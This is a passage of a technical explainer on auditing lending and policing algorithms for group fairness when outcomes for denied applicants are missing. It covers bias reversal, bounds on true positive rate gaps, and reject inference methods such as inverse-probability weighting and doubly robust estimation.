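Kallus and Zhou's main application is New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program, which let police stop and question people on reasonable suspicion and sometimes search them. Police stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops found no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou imagine a model that chooses whom to stop and search for weapons. Being innocent corresponds to repaying a loan, and not being stopped corresponds to receiving one. Equal opportunity then means police stop innocent people at the same rate in every racial group.

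They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to records of people whom police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They then used the method of Hardt and colleagues to make two adjusted versions of the rule, one that satisfied equal opportunity among the people in those records and one that satisfied equalized odds. To estimate how each version would treat the city, they reweighted the stops so that the mix of precincts and races matched census survey data. The table gives the share of innocent people each version would target.

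| | Equal opportunity version | Equalized odds version |
|---|---|---|
| **Every group, stop records** | 11% | 14% |
| **White, city** | 11% | 15% |
| **Black, city** | 14% | 17% |
| **Black Hispanic, city** | 15% | 19% |
| **Other, city** | 16% | 17% |
| **White Hispanic, city** | 20% | 22% |

Both versions are designed to target innocent people at the same rate in every group in the stop records, but in the city both would target innocent white people least often. The equalized odds version also misses 20% of weapon carriers in every group in the stop records, but in the city it would miss 22% of white carriers and 12% of white Hispanic carriers.

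The city figures are estimates, since nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers. They assume that people of the same race in the same precinct have the same other characteristics whether or not police stopped them. Those characteristics include 30 indicators of why an officer was suspicious, which are recorded only for people who were stopped. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The ordering of the groups is more credible, because much of it comes from where police made their stops, which the records show.

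### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, show that an algorithm trained on prejudiced decisions can reverse the prejudice instead of repeating it. In their model, the more prejudiced the original decision-maker was against a group, the more the trained algorithm favours that group. They call this bias reversal.

Suppose the officers in the running example interviewed every low scorer and learned things that aren't in the files. In both groups, a quarter of the low scorers have a 70% chance of repaying, a quarter have a 50% chance and the remaining half have a 40% chance, for an average of 50%. The officers are prejudiced, so they approve low scorers from group A whose chance is at least 50% but require at least 70% for group B. They approve 100 low scorers from each group, of whom 60 repay in group A and 70 repay in group B.

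A model trained on these counts from the lender's files, using score and group, will predict that 60% of low scorers in group A and 70% in group B will repay. With a cut-off at 65%, it would approve every low scorer in group B and none in group A, although the two sets of low scorers are equally likely to repay. Group B looks better in the files because the officers were harsher towards it and approved only its strongest applicants.

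Rambachan and Roth prove the general result by splitting the repayment rate of approved applicants into the rate for everyone with the same recorded data and the average advantage, in unrecorded information, of those who cleared the bar. Raising the bar for a group can only increase this advantage or leave it unchanged, and it doesn't affect the other group's rate. The result also holds if the officers make random errors in judging applicants, under a mild condition on the errors.

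"Favours" here means that the model approves more people from the group, not that the model is accurate. In the example, the predictions are too high by 10 points for A's low scorers and by 20 points for B's, and half the low scorers in group B who got loans under the new model would default. Rambachan and Roth make the same distinction, and they take no position on whether any version of the algorithm is fair.

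Bias reversal also depends on what the model learns to predict. Rambachan and Roth show that a model trained to imitate the human decision inherits the prejudice, and so does one that treats every unselected person as having the unwanted outcome. The lender's files give all three results for low scorers:

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Repayment, from approved loans only** | 60% | 70% |
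| **Approval by the officers** | 50% | 25% |
| **Repayment, with denied applicants counted as defaults** | 30% | 17.5% |

Group B comes out ahead in the first row and well behind in the other two, although the people and decisions are the same in all three. A lender choosing among these models for profit would not reliably pick the one that helps group B. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) considers a firm hiring from a disadvantaged group. It finds that the reversing model is better for the firm up to some level of prejudice in the original decisions, and that the model that reproduces the prejudice is better beyond that level.

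The law may also bar the model from using group membership. A model that uses only the score would pool the two groups' low scorers and predict the same 65% repayment rate (130 out of 200) for both. Rambachan and Roth show that bias reversal still occurs under a ban on using group membership if the other recorded data reveal it. If the data reveal it only partly, more prejudice can widen or narrow the gap between the groups.

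### The assumption that separates the two results

Rambachan and Roth also test their theory on Stop, Question and Frisk, using data on over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They treat officers' stated reasons for each stop as information that the officers had but the analyst lacks. They then delete some searches to imitate police forces with different degrees of prejudice against African Americans, and train models on the rest. As the simulated prejudice grows, a model trained on search results places fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models trained on the other two targets place more there.

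The two papers started from the same program and reached conclusions that sound opposite. Kallus and Zhou measure error rates after a fairness adjustment, while Rambachan and Roth examine the predictions of an unadjusted model. But the papers differ more deeply in what they assume about unrecorded information.

Kallus and Zhou mostly assume selection on recorded information, meaning that approved and denied applicants in the same group with the same recorded data would repay at the same rate. The model then learns the right repayment rate for each kind of applicant, and the approved-only calculation is wrong only because the proportions of each kind differ between approved applicants and all applicants. In Rambachan and Roth's setting, the officers also act on unrecorded information. Approved applicants are then more likely to repay than denied applicants with the same record, so the learned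 repayment rates are too high, and they are highest for the group held to the stricter approval standard.

Kallus and Zhou need this assumption to read a score as a true probability of repaying and to estimate the gap among all applicants. They don't need it for their formula for the residual gap, which is arithmetic and holds for any score, including a mistaken one. They defend the assumption by saying that the decision-maker can't see outcomes in advance, only characteristics. That is true, but the defence works only if the analyst's file contains every characteristic the decision-maker used, and an interview or a phone call usually leaves little record. They also mention that the assumption can fail in lending because creditworthy applicants may take a better offer elsewhere.

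In the running example, the rule that approves only high scorers has a gap in true positive rates of about 19 points under selection on recorded information. Under the interview story, 100 of A's low scorers and 200 of B's would repay. If each group has 750 creditworthy applicants, as in the completed table, then 650 in group A and 550 in group B have high scores. The true positive rates are 87% and 73%, and the gap is 13 points. Both stories fit every number in the lender's files, and the gap calculated from those files alone is 6 points.

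The lender also can't tell the explanations apart by comparing repayment among approved low scorers. B's repaid more often than A's, which a higher bar for B would produce, but B's low scorers might also be better risks. In a simulation in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a biased gate admits the top 10% of candidates, and 92% of those admitted come from the favoured group. The few disfavoured candidates who get in have an average chance of success of 34%, against 18% for the favoured ones. But the same analysis shows that the averages of admitted groups can differ without any bias, because of how selection works.

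### Which effect occurs in practice

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found selection bias in 85% of the 14 standard research datasets they examined from lending, criminal justice, hiring and admissions. They add that the applicant pool can itself be a selected group. If women have learned not to apply to a firm because it rarely hires them, an audit that covers every applicant can still make the firm look fair. A lender's audit could have the same problem even if the lender recovered the missing outcome for every denied applicant.

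There is also fairly direct evidence that selection damages credit models. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) compares scorecards, the models lenders use to rank applicants, on real credit data. Training on previously accepted applicants made the scorecard worse on all four measures of performance. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that selection was random. Tests of this kind usually look for a link between approval and repayment that the recorded data leave unexplained, so the result is evidence against the assumption that approval depended only on recorded information. The comparison does not cover groups, so it can't show whether selection hid or reversed a gap between them.

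Coston and colleagues compared groups using 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. People from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications and received 19.7% of the funded loans. The researchers built several models to predict default and measured the difference in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions. For every method they tried, the difference was smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants.

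That matches Kallus and Zhou's prediction, but the experiment could hardly have supported bias reversal. Since nobody knows how the unfunded applicants would have behaved, Coston and colleagues estimated each applicant's chances of funding and of default from the recorded data and drew simulated outcomes from those estimates. This built the assumption of selection on recorded information into the experiment.

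The strongest evidence comes from bail decisions, where some judges release people similar to those other judges detain, so some outcomes that would otherwise be missing are recorded. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) study 567,687 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They train a model on released defendants to predict misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and compare the scores of Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. They estimate how detained defendants would have behaved using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release at least 85% of defendants.

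The model trained on released defendants gives Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. After the correction for selection, the difference is 2.7 points, so in this case the released-only model understated the gap only slightly. Most of the gap came from the inputs, such as prior felony convictions, which Black defendants were more likely to have than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. When Arnold and colleagues removed the racial gap using released defendants only, as a lender without outcomes for denied applicants would have to do, between 0.2 and 0.4 points remained in the full population.

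Correcting for selection still cut the model's average squared error by about 12.5%. In Kallus and Zhou's terms, the model was wrong about both groups by similar amounts.

The estimate of 2.7 points is imprecise, with a standard error of 1 point, and other ways of extrapolating from lenient judges gave estimates from 2.1 to 4.2 points. A moderate hidden gap is therefore possible. Missing outcomes may also distort the calculation more in lending than in New York bail. Judges there released 72% of defendants (76% of white and 69% of Black defendants), so most outcomes were on record for both groups. The Australian bank funded fewer than half of its applications, and the lender in the running example has no outcomes for half of group B.

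## Bounds on the gap that do not guess the missing outcomes

An auditor who can't learn how denied applicants would have behaved can still work out every value the true positive rate might take. The only unknown is u, the number of a group's denied applicants who would have repaid:

true positive rate = repaid / (repaid + u)

where "repaid" counts the approved applicants who repaid. The lender knows that u is at least zero and at most the number of people it denied. Putting in those two extremes gives the **worst-case bounds**, the lowest and highest values of the rate over every possible set of missing outcomes.

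In group A, 630 borrowers repaid and the lender denied 300 people. If none of the 300 would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100%, and if all of them would have, it is 630 / 930, or 67.7%. For group B, the same calculation gives a range of 450 / 950, or 47.4%, to 100%. The files don't link the denied applicants of one group to those of the other, so any value for A is possible with any value for B. The gap, A minus B, can therefore be as low as −32.3 points (67.7 − 100) and as high as +52.6 (100 − 47.4). The 24-point gap in the completed table lies inside this range, but so do a gap of zero and a large gap in the other direction.

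The false positive rate depends on the same unknown:

false positive rate = defaulted / (defaulted + denied − u)

This gives a false positive rate of 18.9% to 100% for group A and 9.1% to 100% for group B. Raising u lowers the true positive rate and raises the false positive rate, so the two can't vary independently. If group A's true positive rate is 100%, its false positive rate must be 18.9%.

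Because of this link, an auditor can prove that the lender violates equalized odds, whatever the missing outcomes are. The lender made 630 good loans and 70 bad ones in group A, 1.4 times the 450 and 50 it made in group B. If it approved creditworthy applicants at the same rate in both groups, and would-be defaulters at the same rate too, A must have 1.4 times as many applicants of each kind as B. Group A would then have 1,400 applicants, but both groups have 1,000. The same proof works whenever one group has both more good loans and more bad loans per 1,000 applicants than the other.

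Equal opportunity is still possible in the example, but if the missing outcomes make the true positive rates equal, the false positive rate is at least 9.8 points higher in group A than in group B.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

A range of 85 points for the equal opportunity gap is of little use to a regulator. To narrow it, an auditor has to assume something about the denied applicants. A mild assumption is that they would repay no more often than approved applicants, since the lender was trying to pick good risks. In the example, this caps their repayment rate at 90%. A floor needs a separate argument. A floor of 30% assumes that denied applicants would repay at least half as often as A's low scorers, who had the lowest repayment rate of any approved group in the files, at 60%.

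| Assumption about denied applicants | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap (A − B), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 67.7% to 100% | 47.4% to 100% | −32.3 to +52.6 |
| **At most 90% would repay** | 70% to 100% | 50% to 100% | −30 to +50 |
| **30% to 90% would repay** | 70% to 87.5% | 50% to 75% | −5 to +37.5 |
| **Same rate in both groups, any value** | 67.7% to 100% | 47.4% to 100% | 0 to +20.4 |
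| **Same rate in both groups, 30% to 90%** | 70% to 87.5% | 50% to 75% | +12.5 to +20 |

The cap alone narrows the bounds very little, but the floor narrows them much more because it rules out the case that gives the highest possible true positive rates, in which almost no denied applicant would have repaid.

Assuming that denied applicants in both groups would repay at the same rate r doesn't narrow the range of possible true positive rates for either group, but it does determine the direction of the gap. The true positive rates are 630 / (630 + 300r) for group A and 450 / (450 + 500r) for group B. Group B has more denied applicants and fewer good loans, so its true positive rate is lower for any positive r.

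But the true gap in the example, 24 points, falls outside the bounds in the last two rows. In the completed table, 40% of A's denied applicants and 60% of B's would repay, so the assumption of a common rate is false. An auditor who relied on it would get the direction of the gap right but underestimate its size.

### The break-even value

The auditor can instead ask how different the denied applicants of the two groups would have to be for the gap to vanish. Let r_A and r_B be the shares who would repay. The two true positive rates are equal when

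300 r_A / 630 = 500 r_B / 450

which gives r_B = (3/7) r_A. This is the **break-even value**. Leaving aside the case where no denied applicant would repay, equal opportunity holds only if B's denied applicants would repay at three sevenths, or 43%, of the rate of A's. If 70% of A's denied applicants would repay, 30% of B's would have to. Above three sevenths the gap favours A, and below it the gap favours B.

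The auditor can assess whether that is plausible in several ways. One is to restate the value in terms of base rates. Equal true positive rates require base rates in the same ratio as the good loans, 630 to 450. If 75% of A's applicants would repay, then only about 54% of B's would. Someone who knows the two populations, or has outside data on how often each falls behind on debts, can judge whether they differ that much.

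Differences in score alone can't close the gap. Of B's 500 denied applicants, 300 have low scores, against 100 of A's 300. This difference would matter most if every denied high scorer would repay and no denied low scorer would. The repayment rates would then be 200 / 300 in group A and 200 / 500 in group B, so B's rate would be 60% of A's, which is still above 43%. For the gap to close, B's denied applicants would also have to repay at least 29% less often than A's denied applicants *with the same score*.

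The auditor would then look for reasons to expect this. In the example, the officers approved a smaller share of B's low scorers than of A's, and B's approved low scorers repaid more often than A's. This suggests the opposite but doesn't prove it. A lender who claims that the gap isn't real has to explain why B's denied applicants would be so much less likely to repay than their files suggest.

### Limits for each kind of applicant

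A single limit for all denied applicants ignores most of what the lender has on file. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set a separate limit for each kind of applicant. Among people with the same recorded data x, the lender can measure how often those it approved defaulted. The auditor then chooses a floor and a ceiling for the difference between the denied and the approved:

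floor(x) ≤ P(default | denied, x) − P(default | approved, x) ≤ ceiling(x)

Setting both limits to zero gives selection on recorded information. Making them as wide as probabilities allow gives the worst-case bounds. The auditor can choose anything in between, most simply a pair of multipliers. Multipliers of 1 and 2 assume that denied applicants default at least as often as approved applicants with the same recorded data, and at most twice as often. Rambachan and colleagues also show how to derive the limits from data, using either an outcome that stands in for the missing one, such as default on a credit card, or differences in leniency among decision-makers.

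Older methods place limits on how much unrecorded information could have affected past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues think this is hard to reason about in lending, because a loan goes ahead only if the bank approves it and the applicant then accepts. They place limits on the outcomes instead, which a credit analyst is more likely to have a view on.

In the running example, approved high scorers defaulted 5% of the time in both groups, and approved low scorers defaulted 40% of the time in group A and 30% in group B. With multipliers from 1 to 2, 200 to 250 of A's denied applicants would repay, and 300 to 400 of B's. The true positive rates are 71.6% to 75.9% for A and 52.9% to 60% for B, so the gap is 11.6 to 23 points. The gap can reach zero only if the upper multiplier is at least about 3.2. At that point 96% of B's denied low scorers would default, while A's denied applicants would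 default no more often than its approved applicants with the same score. The true gap is 24 points, just above the upper bound of 23, because A's denied applicants default far more often in the completed table than a multiplier of 2 allows.

### Why the calculation is a linear-fractional program

Past decisions are an easy case, since everyone the lender approved has an outcome and the unknown appears only in the denominator. A new rule would approve some people whom the lender denied, so the unknown enters the numerator too. Take the rule that approves every high scorer and denies every low scorer. In group A, let h be the number of the 200 denied high scorers who would repay, and l the number of the 100 denied low scorers. The rule's true positive rate is

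(570 + h) / (630 + h + l)

The numerator and denominator are both linear in the unknowns, so their ratio is linear-fractional. Its highest possible value is 770 / 830, or 92.8%, with h = 200 and l = 0. Its lowest is 570 / 730, or 78.1%, with h = 0 and l = 100. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator would give 770 / 630, more than 100%, because it sets h to 200 in the numerator and zero in the denominator. For group B the range is 50.7% to 89.2%, so the gap for the new rule lies between −11.1 and +42.1 points.

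Real files contain thousands of kinds of applicants, each with its own unknown. Rambachan and colleagues handle them with a method that Charnes and Cooper published in 1962. It divides every unknown by the denominator, adds a variable for the reciprocal of the denominator, and requires the rescaled denominator to equal 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The same method bounds the false positive rate, with default in place of repayment. In simulations with 500 to 2,500 records, the estimated bounds on the true positive rate were within half a percentage point of the actual bounds on average.

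The gap between groups is harder to bound because it is the difference of two such ratios. Rambachan and colleagues subtract one group's lowest rate from the other's highest, and they warn that this range can be wider than necessary. In the table above, under the assumption of a common repayment rate, subtracting the extremes gives a range of −32.3 to +52.6, but the gap can only lie between 0 and 20.4 because the same r applies to both groups.

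When no assumption links the two groups' missing outcomes, the exact range for the gap runs from one group's lowest possible rate minus the other's highest to its highest minus the other's lowest. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) uses this to compute ranges in a setting with even less data than lending. It studies programs such as job training, where the people who should be selected are those who would find work with the training but not without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so even a randomized trial doesn't generally determine the true positive rates or the gap. The trial does determine them if the training never keeps anyone from finding work. If it might, the width of the range depends on how many people the auditor thinks it could harm.

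### The Commonwealth Bank study

Rambachan and colleagues applied the framework to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, from the same two years that Coston and colleagues studied. The median loan was AU$10,000, and the median interest rate was 14.9%. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. They trained a credit score on funded loans only and asked how its measured performance would change if unfunded applicants were riskier than their data suggested. To do this, they fixed the lower multiplier at 1 and raised the upper one.

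If funded and unfunded applicants with the same data default equally often, the score's average squared error is 0.143. If unfunded applicants may default up to twice as often, the error could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182. The error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income, 24% larger than the 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups start to overlap when the limit is 1.69 instead of 2, so the score could be equally accurate for both only if unfunded applicants default at least 1.69 times as often as funded applicants with the same data.

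This break-even value applies to squared error, which measures how far predictions fall from outcomes, and not to equal opportunity or equalized odds. The study's closest measure to those is the AUC, which summarizes true and false positive rates over all cut-offs. The lower-income half had a slightly better AUC, at 0.616 against 0.603, but with a multiplier of only 1.25 the ranges overlapped, at 0.581 to 0.654 for lower incomes and 0.567 to 0.653 for higher incomes. The gap between income groups is therefore fairly robust in squared error but not in AUC.

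A multiplier of 1.69 raises a default rate of 2% only to 3.4%, and a bank that funds a third of its applications could easily have turned away people who are that much riskier. The lower multiplier of 1 may be too high, since the unfunded may include creditworthy people who took a better offer elsewhere. The error figures are also puzzling, because predicting 2% for every funded loan would give a squared error of about 0.02, far below 0.143. The study is more useful as an example of how to run such an analysis than as evidence of how accurately a bank can score poorer customers.

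The assumption about hidden differences also affects who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score on the assumption that unfunded applicants may default up to twice as often as funded ones. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching between the two scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

So far the auditor has measured one rule, but a court or regulator may care more about whether a better one exists. Under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, a hiring practice that disproportionately harms one group can be unlawful even if it is job-related, when another practice would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Lawyers call the other practice a less discriminatory alternative.

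*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, by Liu, Molinari and Velez, shows how to search for an alternative to the current rule when outcomes are missing. The alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of these counts. The result places no restriction on why outcomes are missing, but it holds only when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the difference in *approval rates*, which is a measure of demographic parity, not equalized odds.

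The test fills in every missing outcome with the current rule's decision. It counts a denied applicant as someone who would repay if the rule would approve her, and as someone who would default if the rule would deny her. This makes the current rule right about every missing case, so no other set of outcomes makes it harder to beat. If an alternative still makes fewer mistakes in both groups, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

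Suppose a lender's rule denies everyone who has been in their job for less than two years. Before the rule, the lender's officers approved 80% of such applicants in each group, and 90% of those approved repaid. So 72% of all these applicants repaid, 8% defaulted and 20% have no outcome. Even when the test counts that 20% as defaults, denying everyone is wrong 72% of the time and approving everyone is wrong 28% of the time. If short job tenure is more common in the group with the lower approval rate, approving these applicants also narrows the gap in approval rates, so the lender has a less discriminatory alternative. If the officers had approved only half of these applicants, with the same 90% repaying, 45% of the total would have repaid, 5% would have defaulted and 50% would have no outcome. Counting that 50% as defaults makes approving everyone wrong 55% of the time, so the test does not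 show a certain improvement.

Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that whenever the current rule fails the test, a single alternative beats it whatever the missing outcomes are. That alternative doesn't use group membership, and it gives both groups the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy possible without widening the gap in approval rates. The auditor finds it by solving an optimization problem with two unknowns.

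The test can prove that an alternative exists but cannot rule one out, because a rule that passes is unbeatable under at least one set of missing outcomes, which may not be the true one. The result also does not carry over to equal opportunity. True positive rates, unlike approval rates, depend on the missing outcomes, so the outcomes that most favour the current rule on accuracy may not be the ones that most favour it on fairness. The draft, dated October 2026, does not yet apply the test to real data, and a way to allow for sampling error is still in progress.

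The theorem also requires that every kind of applicant include some who repaid and some who defaulted. Lenders with a fixed minimum credit score break this condition. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, studied 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, of which 53,367 led to loans with a known result. About 46% of the applications were below LendingClub's minimum score of 660, and none of those became a loan, so those applicants cannot be compared with similar borrowers.

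### Are the ranges too wide to be useful?

Critics often say that bounds are too wide to decide anything, and both the range of −32 to +53 points in the example and the LendingClub data support them. Mansouri ranks prediction models instead of comparing groups of people, but he uses the same kind of limit, here a cap on how much the *odds* of default may differ between applicants with and without a recorded outcome. He scores each model by the average error among its worst predictions.

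He tested the method on the 53,367 loans by hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, with a true multiplier of 3, and checking the results against the hidden outcomes. Using ranges computed with the correct multiplier, he could rank 37 of 60 pairs of models by their worst 5% of predictions, all correctly, but none of the 60 by their worst 10%. When he assumed no hidden difference, he could rank the models in all 120 comparisons, but 16 of those rankings were wrong.

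The better method depends on how the result will be used. Someone who must pick a model today would rather have the method that ranked 104 of the 120 pairs correctly than the one that ranked 37 correctly. But anyone deciding whether to accuse a lender of discrimination or clear it has more reason to want the second method, which ranked no pairs incorrectly, even though it left 83 unranked.

More data of the same kind narrows the reported range but can't remove the part of its width that comes from the missing outcomes. In Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 records cut the average width from 0.61 to 0.15, but the missing outcomes accounted for 0.095 at every sample size. An auditor who wants a narrower range from the same records has to add an assumption, and using the bounds at least requires stating it.

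Choosing the limit is harder. When Mansouri set the multiplier below 2 although the correct multiplier was 3, the ranges, before any allowance for sampling error, never contained the true value. An auditor hired by the lender could pick a wide limit and report that a gap is not certain, and one hired by the plaintiffs could pick a narrow limit and report that it is. Publishing the break-even value avoids that choice and lets both sides argue about whether B's denied applicants could be that much worse.

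Some missing outcomes also add far more to the uncertainty than others. When Mansouri revealed about 16% of the hidden outcomes, choosing those that added most, the uncertainty fell by a median of 61%, compared with 16% when the cases were picked at random. This was possible because the loans had been made and Mansouri had only hidden their results, whereas a lender has no results for the people it denied.

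## Estimating missing outcomes from application records

A lender that wants a single figure for the gap has to estimate how its denied applicants would have behaved. It has something to work from, because it usually keeps their application data. The standard methods all rely on **selection on recorded information**, which in symbols is:

P(Y = 1 | D = 0, x, g) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x, g)

Here x stands for everything on file about an applicant and g for the group. The lender can measure the right-hand side from its loans and use it as an estimate of the left. The credit industry calls this kind of estimation **reject inference**.

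### Scoring the denied applicants

The most direct method, extrapolation, is to train a model on approved applicants and apply it to denied ones. In the running example, the model can be the repayment rate among approved applicants in each group and score band. Approved high scorers repaid 95% of the time in both groups, and approved low scorers repaid 60% of the time in group A and 70% in group B. Group A has 200 denied high scorers and 100 denied low scorers, so the lender expects 190 + 60 = 250 of them to repay. Group B has 200 denied high scorers and 300 denied low scorers, so the lender expects 190 + 210 = 400 of them to repay.

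| Past decisions | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denied who would repay, estimated** | 250 | 400 | |
| **Denied who would repay, true** | 120 | 300 | |
| **True positive rate, estimated** | 71.6% | 52.9% | 19 |
| **True positive rate, true** | 84% | 60% | 24 |
| **False positive rate, estimated** | 58.3% | 33.3% | 25 |
| **False positive rate, true** | 28% | 20% | 8 |

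The estimate gets the direction of both gaps right, which the approved-only calculation could not do. It understates the gap in true positive rates by 5 points and overstates the gap in false positive rates by a factor of three. The error is larger for false positive rates because there are fewer defaulters than repayers. Counting 130 too many repayers in group A adds about a sixth to its 750 repayers but removes more than half of its 250 defaulters.

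For a new rule, let N be 1 if the rule would approve an applicant and 0 if not, and let μ be the model's predicted chance that the applicant would repay. Both sums run over everyone in the group who applied:

true positive rate = Σ N μ / Σ μ

The false positive rate has the same form, with 1 − μ in place of μ. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) calls this the plug-in estimate. For the rule that approves only high scorers, the estimate is 760 / 880, or 86.4%, in group A and 570 / 850, or 67.1%, in group B. The gap is 19.3 points, versus 6 points among approved applicants.

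Extrapolation helps an audit more than it helps training. *Fighting Sampling Bias* explains that if selection depends only on recorded information, a model that predicts probabilities, such as a logistic regression, needs no correction. Adding denied applicants to the training data with the model's own predictions as their outcomes gives it no new information. An audit benefits because its denominators then include the denied applicants.

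### Turning predictions into outcomes

Some lenders use hard cut-off augmentation, which counts a denied applicant as a repayer if the predicted chance of repayment is above a chosen level and as a defaulter if it is below. With a level of 50% in the example, every denied applicant counts as a repayer. The true positive rates are then 67.7% and 47.4%, the lowest that the worst-case bounds allow, and the gap is 20 points. The choice of level is arbitrary, but raising it to 65% makes A's low scorers count as defaulters while B's still count as repayers, which widens the gap by 8 points to 28.5.

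Parceling instead assigns outcomes to the denied applicants in each score band using an assumed default rate, which the lender can set higher than the rate among approved applicants. If the lender assumes double the approved applicants' rate in every band, 200 of group A's denied applicants and 300 of group B's count as repayers. The count for B is correct, but the correct count for A is 120. To reach it, the lender would have to assume that denied applicants default eight times as often as approved applicants with the same score, up to a maximum of 100%.

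The lender could not tell from the files that it should use 2 for one group and 8 for the other. More generally, according to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), when approval depended on unrecorded information, reject inference relies entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate. The paper calls this the most relevant case.

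### Inverse-probability weighting

The lender can also count each approved applicant more than once to represent similar applicants it denied, without assigning outcomes to the denied applicants. Credit analysts call this augmentation, and statisticians call it **inverse-probability weighting**. In an example from *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), applications have an 80% chance of rejection, so each approved one counts 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 times.

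Let π be the chance that the lender would approve someone with the same recorded data. For a new rule,

true positive rate = Σ (D Y N / π) / Σ (D Y / π)

Only approved applicants who repaid contribute, since D Y is zero for everyone else. In group A, the lender approved 75% of high scorers, so each of the 570 who repaid counts 4/3 times, for a total of 760. It approved half the low scorers, so the 60 who repaid count twice, for a total of 120. In group B, the weights for high and low scorers are 1.5 and 4, and the totals are 570 and 280. The results are again 86.4% and 67.1%. The two methods give the same results here because both use the same score bands. With thousands of recorded characteristics, one method needs a model of repayment and the other a model of approval, so their results can differ.

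This formula holds only if the rule uses nothing beyond the recorded data. If an analyst evaluates the lender's past decisions by replacing N with D, the numerator and denominator become identical and the result is 100%, the same useless figure as in the approved-only calculation. For past decisions, the numerator needs no weights because the lender has an outcome for everyone in it. The true positive rate for group A is then 630 / 880, or 71.6%, as before.

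Kallus and Zhou use such weights to correct the overly strict cut-offs in their simulated loan market, where the lender approved people using only recorded information.

Weighting requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, a condition called positivity. It can't estimate outcomes for applicants the lender never approved, such as those below LendingClub's minimum score. Extrapolation still produces an estimate for them, but that estimate depends on the shape of the model, which can't be checked without loans at those scores. Weighting is also unstable when the chance of approval was very small, because if the lender approved 1% of some kind of applicant, each approved borrower represents 100 applicants, and one default can noticeably change a group's estimated rate.

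Analysts often drop cases for which the decision was almost certain. In a study of a child-welfare hotline, Mishler and colleagues removed the calls with an estimated chance of investigation above 99%, which were about 20% of the total. That makes sense for a screening tool, which isn't needed for calls that workers will investigate anyway. But a lender that dropped its almost certain denials would remove some of the creditworthy people whom equal opportunity is meant to protect.

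### Doubly robust estimation

**Doubly robust estimation** combines the two models. For each applicant, the analyst computes

φ = μ + (D / π) × (Y − μ)

For a denied applicant, D is zero, so φ equals the prediction. For an approved applicant, the analyst adds the recorded outcome minus the prediction, weighted to represent similar people whom the lender denied. The true positive rate is then Σ N φ / Σ φ, and the false positive rate is the same ratio with 1 − φ in place of φ.

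Suppose the lender's repayment model ignores group and predicts a 65% chance of repayment for every low scorer. The plug-in estimate is then 890 repayers in group A and 830 in group B, and the gap for the rule that approves high scorers shrinks to 16.7 points. The model predicted 65 repayers among A's 100 approved low scorers, but there were 60. Multiplying the error of −5 by the weight of 2 lowers A's total by 10, back to 880. The model also predicted 65 repayers among B's 100 approved low scorers, but there were 70. Multiplying the error of +5 by the weight of 4 raises B's total by 20, to 850. With both corrections, the gap returns to 19.3 points.

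Wrong weights also do no harm if the predictions are correct in each band, because the misses cancel out within the band. The estimate is therefore right if either model is right. When both models are slightly off, the error depends on the product of their errors, so if each is off by about 10%, the estimate is off by something like 1%. Mishler and colleagues prove a version of this for equalized odds. Their proof requires the analyst to fit the two models on different records from the ones used for the averages, or to assume that the models are well behaved.

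Doubly robust estimation cannot make up for information missing from the file. Even with perfect models of approval and repayment by score and group, it estimates 880 repayers in group A and 850 in group B, when the true number is 750 in each.

### When loan officers know more than the file

The estimates are wrong because the officers used information that is missing from the records. Suppose, as in the interview example, that half the low scorers in each group would repay. The completed table then implies that only 80 of A's 200 denied high scorers would repay, while applying the repayment rate of A's approved high scorers gives 190. The officers had a good reason, not recorded in the file, to deny most of them.

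Missing information of this kind can make the estimated gap too large or too small. In the interview example, the true gap for the rule that approves only high scorers is 13.3 points. The approved-only figure is 7 points too low, and the estimates from all three methods are 6 points too high. For past decisions, the estimated gap is too small.

Valdrighi and colleagues give an exact formula for the error. Let r be the share of a group that the lender denied. Let e be the predicted repayment rate among those denied applicants minus the true one, and let f be the group's estimated base rate. Then

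estimated true positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − r e / f)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Denied share, r** | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **Prediction error, e** | (250 − 120) / 300 = 0.433 | (400 − 300) / 500 = 0.20 |
| **Estimated base rate, f** | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| **r e / f** | 0.148 | 0.118 |
| **Estimated rate** | 84% × 0.852 = 71.6% | 60% × 0.882 = 52.9% |

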